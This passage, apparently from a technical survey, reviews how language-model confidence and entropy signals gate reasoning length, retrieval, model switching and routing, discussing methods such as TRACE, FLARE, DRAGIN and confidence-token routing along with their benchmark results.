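A gentler way to shorten a trace is to let the model continue but stop it from doubting itself. Huang, Lin and colleagues, in *Efficient Reasoning for Large Reasoning Language Models via Certainty-Guided Reflection Suppression*, do this by blocking words such as "wait", "but", "alternatively" and "hmm". At every paragraph break, the software asks the model on the side for a tentative final answer and computes a certainty score from the average entropy $\bar H$ of that answer's tokens:

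$$C = 1 - \frac{\bar H}{\ln V}, \qquad p = \max\left(0, \frac{C - 0.9}{0.1}\right)$$

where *V* is the size of the vocabulary. Until the next paragraph break, the software blocks the listed words at each token with probability *p*.

As in EDEN, dividing by ln *V* distorts the scale, though here it makes the gate block reflection too often, even when the model can't choose between two answers and should reflect. Suppose the tentative answer is a single token and the model is split evenly between two candidates. With a vocabulary of 150,000, certainty is 0.94, and the gate blocks reflection 42% of the time. If the answer has three tokens and only the first is evenly split, certainty is 0.98, and the gate blocks reflection 81% of the time.

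The results are averages over AIME 2024, AMC 2023 (an easier school contest), MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | With suppression | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.5% | 72.5% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.3% | 75.9% | 29% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.1% | 80.8% | 25% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.2% | 79.2% | 31% |

For the two middle models, this is a saving at equal accuracy. The gains of less than one point are too small to count as improvements. Qwen3-32B loses three points, mostly because its GPQA score falls from 71.4% to 64.0%, a difference of about 15 questions. The comparison includes no method that blocks the same words at random or all the time, so it is unclear how much the certainty score contributes.

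### A wrong answer at 0.91 confidence

A single high confidence reading can end the reasoning too soon. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model evaluates a sum of complex numbers whose correct value is 1997/2, or 998.5. After each step, the software prompts the model for a tentative answer. The model first gives 1, then 1997, and at the third step 998, with a confidence of 0.91. A gate with a threshold of 0.9 would stop there. At the fourth step the model corrects its omission of the last term, and it answers 1997/2 from then on.

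Their method, TRACE, requires the answer to last. It looks at the five most recent steps and scores each candidate answer *a* by

$$S(a) = \alpha\,\frac{n_a}{5} + (1-\alpha)\,\bar c_a$$

where $n_a$ is the number of those steps that gave the answer and $\bar c_a$ is the average confidence when they did. Reasoning stops when a score reaches 0.8. With α at 0.7, the answer 998 scores 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.91 = 0.41, far too low. No answer can reach 0.8 until it has appeared in four of the last five steps, even at full confidence.

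The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, followed by the number of tokens used as a share of the number used in full reasoning. DEER, an earlier method, stops after a single confident answer. Dynasor stops when consecutive tentative answers agree and doesn't use token probabilities.

| Model | Full reasoning | DEER | Dynasor | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5% | 76.3% / 74% | 77.3% / 83% | 79.3% / 70% |
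| Qwen3-4B | 76.9% | 73.4% / 80% | 73.9% / 86% | 75.7% / 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.7% | 75.6% / 81% | 79.5% / 87% | 80.7% / 78% |
| DeepSeek Llama 8B | 62.7% | 57.9% / 84% | 61.0% / 89% | 61.2% / 79% |

TRACE uses 21% to 30% fewer tokens but loses 1.2 to 2.0 points of accuracy. It is 2.3 to 5.1 points more accurate than DEER, which stops on one confident answer, and uses fewer tokens. Most of that gain seems to come from requiring answers to agree, since Dynasor is also more accurate than DEER with every model, though it uses more tokens. Adding confidence to agreement mainly lets TRACE stop sooner. In an ablation at matched token budgets, combining the two did at least as well as using either alone, and helped most on harder benchmarks.

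A stable answer can still be wrong, because the model may keep repeating the same error. High confidence after several repetitions is also not independent evidence that the answer is right. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) finds that in models that process images and text, confidence in an answer rises with the number of times the reasoning trace mentions it, even among wrong answers.

### A trained gate that reads one finished trace

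Once a trace is complete, a gate can still save computation by deciding whether the question needs a vote. In *Learning When to Sample*, Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to make this decision. It processes the trace one sentence at a time, using 32 features of each. Twelve are numerical, including the model's confidence in its leading option, the average token entropy, and how both have changed. The other 20 describe the wording, such as the number of hedges like "maybe", the punctuation, and the overlap with the question. The network uses these features to estimate the probability that the final answer is right. If the estimate is high enough, the software keeps the answer. Otherwise it samples up to ten traces and stops when enough of them agree, a procedure called dynamic voting.

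They trained one network per language model on medical exam questions (MedQA). For each benchmark, they used 500 labelled questions to choose the threshold that saved the most tokens while keeping accuracy within half a point of the best. Averaged over the tests, the gate used 72% fewer tokens than a fixed ten-trace vote and 37% fewer than dynamic voting. Accuracy barely changed, falling by 0.4 and 0.3 points respectively, and with GPT-OSS-20B none of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. The 37% saving is the more important result, because dynamic voting already avoids most of the waste.

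On MathQA, a set of math word problems, the chosen threshold for GPT-OSS-20B was only 0.20. The gate therefore accepted traces that the network scored as probably wrong, yet accuracy barely fell, so voting can't have added much on this benchmark. A random gate might have done nearly as well, but the baselines are all voting methods, so this wasn't tested.

Xiong and colleagues also trained versions with only some of the features. Average accuracy over the four benchmarks hardly moved:

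| Features | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical only | 81.8% | 884 |
| Wording only | 81.8% | 911 |
| Both | 82.0% | 805 |

A gate that counts hedges and punctuation, without reading any probabilities, comes within 3% of the numerical gate's token use. Adding the numerical features to the wording features saves a further 12%. Even this comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the numerical features, because counts of generated tokens leave out the work of scoring every answer option after every sentence to compute the model's confidence.

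## Retrieving text or calling a stronger model when confidence falls

When confidence falls, a gate can trigger a search for outside text or hand the work to a larger model. Either can supply a fact that the original model never learned, which longer reasoning or a vote over more sampled answers can't do. Both add information that the model's own probabilities don't contain, as does a failed program test or a process reward model's score.

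### FLARE: searching when a sentence looks doubtful

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, introduced FLARE, which later studies use as a baseline. It works one sentence at a time:

1. The model drafts the next sentence.
2. If every token in the draft has a probability of at least θ, the sentence stays.
3. Otherwise, the software turns the draft into a search query. It either removes the tokens whose probability is below a second threshold, β, or has a language model write a question about the doubtful words.
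4. The software puts the documents it finds in front of the prompt, and the model writes the sentence again.

Suppose the model is summarizing the life of Joe Biden and drafts "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania", when he actually attended the University of Delaware. "Pennsylvania" has a probability of 0.35, and every other token is above 0.6. If θ is 0.5, the draft fails the test because "Pennsylvania" is below θ. If β is 0.4, "Pennsylvania" is also below β, so it is left out of the query, which becomes "Joe Biden attended the University of" or "Which university did Joe Biden attend?" Including "Pennsylvania" might bring back pages about the wrong university. With a page about Biden's education in its prompt, the model can write "Delaware".

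Jiang, Xu and colleagues tested FLARE with GPT-3.5 on up to 500 questions per dataset. Questions in 2WikiMultihopQA require facts from two Wikipedia articles, and StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a pear would sink in water. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Method | 2WikiMultihopQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 28.2 | 72.9 |
| One search, using the question | 39.4 | 68.6 |
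| Search at every sentence, using the previous sentence | 39.0 | 71.0 |
| FLARE | 51.0 | 77.3 |

On 2WikiMultihopQA, most of FLARE's advantage comes from using the drafted next sentence as the search query rather than from the gate. Searching this way at every sentence already scores 48.8%. Accuracy levels off once FLARE searches for more than 60% of sentences, so the gate saves searches there but doesn't raise accuracy. On StrategyQA, accuracy falls when FLARE searches for more than 50% of sentences, and a single search does worse than none. Irrelevant documents can evidently mislead the model, which is a better argument for a gate. On two further datasets, one of conversations and one of open-ended questions, FLARE didn't significantly improve results.

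### DRAGIN: separating facts from wording

FLARE reacts to any improbable token, so synonyms cause false alarms here too. If "attended" had a probability of 0.30 because "studied at" and "graduated from" were about as likely, FLARE would search even if the model gave one university a probability near 1. False alarms are more likely in longer sentences. If each token has an independent 5% chance of falling below the threshold because of wording alone, a 20-token sentence triggers a needless search 64% of the time.

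Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, try to filter out these false alarms by giving each token a score:

$$S_i = H_i \cdot a_i \cdot s_i$$

Here $H_i$ is the token's entropy and $a_i$ is the largest attention weight that any later token gives it. The last factor, $s_i$, is 0 for common function words such as "the" and 1 for all others. When a score exceeds a threshold, the software cuts the text at that token and searches. It builds the query from the earlier words that the model attended to most at that point.

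Suppose "attended" has an entropy of 1.2 nats and a largest later attention weight of 0.2, while "Pennsylvania" has 1.1 nats and 0.6. Multiplying the two values gives scores of 0.24 and 0.66, so with a threshold of 0.5 only "Pennsylvania" triggers a search. An uncertain verb can still trigger one if it shapes the rest of the sentence, because attention measures how much later text draws on a word, not whether the word states a fact. The software also can't score a token until the model has written past it.

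The table shows results for Llama 2 13B, with accuracy in percent followed by the average number of searches. IIRC is a set of reading questions whose passages leave out some of the information needed to answer them.

| When to search | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | StrategyQA | IIRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 18.7 / 0 | 22.3 / 0 | 65.0 / 0 | 16.8 / 0 |
| Once, before answering | 24.5 / 1 | 26.3 / 1 | 65.4 / 1 | 19.6 / 1 |
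| Every sentence | 27.0 / 3.1 | 26.7 / 4.6 | 65.5 / 4.9 | 17.1 / 4.3 |
| FLARE | 22.4 / 1.6 | 18.0 / 3.4 | 65.5 / 0.6 | 13.8 / 5.5 |
| DRAGIN | 30.4 / 2.6 | 31.4 / 3.5 | 68.9 / 4.8 | 18.5 / 2.8 |

DRAGIN has the best score in 10 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. With GPT-3.5, FLARE had beaten no search, but here it does worse in nine of the 12. Su and colleagues attribute this to when FLARE searches. The models here are also much smaller than GPT-3.5, and their probabilities may be a less reliable sign of whether their answers are correct.

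To isolate the effect of timing, Su and colleagues compared the methods on IIRC using the same kind of query for each, the last complete sentence. With Llama 2 13B, DRAGIN's timing scored 18.7%, searching at every sentence scored 17.1%, and FLARE's timing scored 12.8%. With Vicuna-13B, DRAGIN's timing scored 19.6% and searching at every sentence scored 10.3%. This larger gap was mostly due to the harm from frequent searching, since Vicuna-13B scored 17.5% without any search. A single search before answering beat DRAGIN's timing with both models.

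On HotpotQA, the choice of query again affects the score more than the gate does. With Llama 2 13B, searching when DRAGIN's gate triggers but using the preceding sentence as the query scores 25.5%, slightly below the 26.7% from searching at every sentence. Switching to DRAGIN's attention-based query raises the score to 31.4%. Neither paper compares its gate with searching at random positions.

### Always searching, never searching and simple gates

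*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods with much simpler gates, running Llama 3.1 8B on 500 questions from each of six datasets. With a simple gate, the model first answers without searching. A small trained classifier then uses one number from that answer, such as its highest token entropy, to decide whether to search and have the model answer again.

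The table gives average accuracy, then model calls and searches per question. Most questions in three of the datasets require a single fact, and questions in three others require combining several facts.

| Method | Single-fact questions | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never search | 41.9% / 1.0 / 0 | 23.7% / 1.0 / 0 |
| Always search once | 47.3% / 1.0 / 1.00 | 29.5% / 1.0 / 1.00 |
| Highest-entropy gate | 48.9% / 1.6 / 0.65 | 29.7% / 2.0 / 0.98 |
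| FLARE | 44.5% / 2.8 / 1.85 | 29.5% / 4.4 / 3.34 |
| DRAGIN | 48.1% / 4.3 / 2.15 | 34.0% / 5.7 / 2.88 |
| AdaptiveRAG (trained classifier) | 47.0% / 1.8 / 0.83 | 33.6% / 4.5 / 2.87 |
| IRCoT (search at each reasoning step) | 45.1% / 2.7 / 2.71 | 34.3% / 4.0 / 3.97 |

On single-fact questions, the entropy gate is the most accurate method in the table and uses fewer searches than any other method except never searching. Its lead over always searching comes mainly from the trivia dataset TriviaQA, where the model scores 63.6% without searching and 61.0% when it searches every time. The gate searches on 22% of the questions and scores 65.0%, while a gate that picked the same share at random would score about 63.0%. Choosing which questions to search on therefore adds about two points, or ten correct answers. This gain may be slightly overstated, because Moskvoretskii and colleagues report the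 best of several classifiers for each signal.

On multi-step questions, the same gate wastes computation. It triggers a search on nearly every question, so it is about as accurate as always searching, but it needs two model calls instead of one. A gate that tests a first answer is worth using only when the model often knows the answer already, or when a search takes more resources than a model call.

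Searching several times helps on the multi-step questions, but the searches needn't depend on confidence. IRCoT doesn't use token probabilities, yet it is as accurate as DRAGIN, with about one more search and nearly two fewer model calls per question.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also measured how well each signal predicts that the model will answer wrongly without a search. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, DRAGIN averages 0.52, FLARE 0.57 and maximum token entropy 0.67. DRAGIN has the best average accuracy even though it detects missing knowledge barely better than chance, so its strength probably lies in its search queries and in searching more than once.

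### Confident false memories and trained triggers

A model trained on many texts that mention "Biden" and "University of Pennsylvania" together might give "Pennsylvania" a probability of 0.97, and FLARE would accept the sentence. If one other token had the remaining probability, the entropy would be 0.13 nats. DRAGIN multiplies entropy by an attention weight, which can't exceed 1, so its score would be at most 0.13.

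Low entropy can mean different things depending on how the same model is run. *AlphaDiana* (2026) examines Gemma 4 31B on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images. When the model answered directly or through the agent software OpenCode, its wrong attempts included a long tail with low entropy. With another agent program, ZeroClaw, wrong attempts had higher entropy than right ones. A threshold that works in one set-up could therefore fail in another.

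The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that standard uncertainty measures may not rise when retrieved text conflicts with the model's answer. It also notes that a search adds uncertainty if the documents are irrelevant, insufficient or inconsistent with each other.

Training can make a model flag more of its errors. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked an ordinary model to state its confidence after answering, and it stated more than 0.7 on 88.6% of its wrong answers. In a separate experiment, they trained a model to write a special marker during its reasoning whenever it was unsure of a fact. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without the marker and 0 with it. A small added classifier used the model's internal state at the marker to determine whether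 to search.

The trained system sent 576 of 653 wrong answers (88%) to retrieval, compared with 128 of 848 (15%) before training. Of the answers it sent, 83% were wrong. But the trained model answered about 71% of questions wrongly across six datasets, so if the mix of questions was similar, about 71% of answers sent at random would also have been wrong.

*When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) trains a trigger to decide when to search during long reasoning traces. The trigger combines the model's stated confidence, how well the document collection covers the names in the current step, and whether three alternative continuations agree. On MuSiQue, a dataset of difficult multi-step questions, the method reached an F1 score (word overlap with the correct answer) of 71.2% with 1.8 searches per question, while IRCoT reached 65.4% with 3.4 searches.

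Guo, Wu and Yiu conclude that fewer, better-timed searches work better than frequent searches at fixed intervals. But their system also learns to write its own queries, so the comparison with IRCoT doesn't isolate the effect of timing. The result also isn't evidence for using token probabilities, which the researchers left out so that the method would work with models such as o1 that don't expose them.

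Training can also reduce the number of searches directly. *Retrieval as Generation* (2026) describes a model that learns to issue its own searches. Reinforcement learning lowered its average from 1.60 to 1.24 searches per question. R1-Searcher, another trained system, averaged 5.12.

### Switching to a larger model in mid-solution

A larger model can also supply missing knowledge or skill without a document collection. In *Entropy Adaptive Decoding* (Simonds, 2025), a small and a large model take turns writing the same solution. The software averages token entropy over the last five tokens. The large model takes over when this average exceeds a threshold, and the small one resumes when the average drops back below it. Each model must write at least ten tokens before the next switch.

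A single close choice, like the one in the train problem, may not trigger a switch. If the other four tokens are near-certain, its 1.12 bits raise the five-token average to only 0.22 bits, which is below the top of the 0.125 to 0.25 range of thresholds Simonds recommends. Even if the large model takes over, the small one has already written "subtract".

Simonds tested four pairs of models on 1,000 competition mathematics problems. As a rough baseline, the last column gives the expected score if the large model answered a random share of the problems equal to its share of the tokens.

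| Pair | Small alone | Switching | Large alone | Tokens from large model | Random problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B and 3B | 30.4% | 45.2% | 46.4% | 45% | 37.6% |
| Llama 3B and 11B | 48.0% | 50.4% | 52.0% | 43% | 49.7% |
| Qwen 0.5B and 14B | 34.4% | 69.0% | 80.0% | 35% | 50.5% |
| Qwen 1.5B and 14B | 34.4% | 74.3% | 80.1% | 26% | 46.1% |

The abstract highlights the second pair, which keeps 96.7% of the large model's performance. But the small model alone already keeps 92%, and switching is less than a point above the yardstick. The other pairs are more convincing. (The two small Qwen models have the same score in the paper, to a tenth of a point, so one of the two may be a copying error.)

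A better control would switch to the large model at random moments within each solution, because even a badly timed switch might lead to a correct solution. Simonds didn't test this.

The efficiency figures are also incomplete. The reported saving for the last pair, about two thirds, covers only the average number of parameters used per generated token. It leaves out the processing needed after each switch, when the incoming model must read the text that the other one wrote, and the memory needed to keep both models loaded. Simonds gives no running times.

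### Routing by a trained confidence token

Routing whole questions avoids these repeated handovers. In *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small model to end each answer with one of two new tokens, "confident" or "unconfident". For the training data, they ran the original model on questions with known answers, then added "confident" to its right answers and "unconfident" to its wrong ones. They excluded the text of the wrong answers from the training signal, so the model learned to label them "unconfident" without learning to repeat them.

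The confidence score compares the probabilities of the two tokens:

$$c = \frac{p(\text{confident})}{p(\text{confident}) + p(\text{unconfident})}$$

If *c* is below a threshold, the question goes to a larger model. This decision still uses token probabilities, but training has tied these two tokens to correctness.

The table shows the share of questions Llama 3 8B had to pass to Llama 3 70B for the combined system to match the 70B model alone. Lower is better. OpenbookQA contains elementary science questions.

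| Signal | MMLU | OpenbookQA | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 100% | 75% | 92% | 100% |
| Answer probability, original model | 100% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Answer probability, fine-tuned model | 90% | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Trained confidence token | 39% | 49% | 65% | 40% |

The third row is a useful control because fine-tuning makes the small model better at the task, so it needs less help whatever the signal. Comparing the third and fourth rows shows that the new tokens add a great deal on MMLU and MedQA and very little on GSM8K. At these rates, the combined system was about twice as fast per token as the large model on MMLU and MedQA, not counting network delays. With Mistral 7B as the small model, the system had to send 50% to 75% of questions to the large model.

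The confidence signal transfers less well than Chuang and colleagues suggest. After training on OpenbookQA instead of MMLU, Llama 3 8B had to send 70% of MMLU questions to a stronger model, up from about 40%. Chuang and colleagues call the degradation slight, but that is true only for Mistral, whose rate rose from 70% to 75%.

The examples include one success and two kinds of failure. On a question about catheters, the small model chose a wrong answer and marked it as unconfident, and the large model corrected it. On a history question, the small model marked a right answer as unconfident, so the call to the large model was unnecessary. On a question about processor design, it marked a wrong answer as confident, so the user would have received that answer even though the large model would have answered correctly.

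### Searching an image for evidence

An image may contain the information a model needs in a detail too small to read until the model zooms in. The model has to guess where that detail is before it can crop the right region. In *Test-Time Scaling over Perception*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem by sampling several traces that can inspect different parts of the image. If each trace has a 30% chance of finding the right region, there is a 94% chance that at least one of eight independent traces will find it.

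The system then needs a way to decide which traces to believe. It scores each one by its *k* most uncertain tokens:

$$s = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t \in J} H_t$$

where *J* is the set of positions with the highest entropy. These should be places where the model chooses the coordinates of a crop, reads an unclear detail or settles on an answer. In each round, the software ranks eight traces and withholds the most uncertain 40%, or three of the eight after rounding.

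The model summarizes the remaining traces in a ledger that lists confirmed observations and conflicts, with a region to inspect again for each conflict. In the next round, half the traces start with this ledger and half start from scratch. After four rounds, a vote over the retained traces determines the answer, with more weight given to the less uncertain ones.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues tested their system with Qwen3-VL-8B, removing one component at a time and averaging the results over six test sets. The full system scored 89.8%, compared with 87.4% for a majority vote over the same number of traces. Removing the entropy gate lowered the score by 0.9 points to 88.9%, and removing the ledger lowered it by 2.1 points to 87.7%. Half of the gate's contribution comes from one test set, where it added 2.7 points, probably three questions out of 115.

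Removing the gate also leaves more traces in the vote, and the study doesn't test a version that withholds traces at random. The full system generated fewer tokens than the strongest competing method, but its four rounds must run one after another, which can make it slower.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that entropy can't detect a confident misreading. To catch these errors, they rely on the ledger, which records an observation only if independent traces agree on it and the image supports it. However, the same model performs both checks, so if it misreads a blurred number the same way in every crop, the error can enter the ledger as a confirmed fact.
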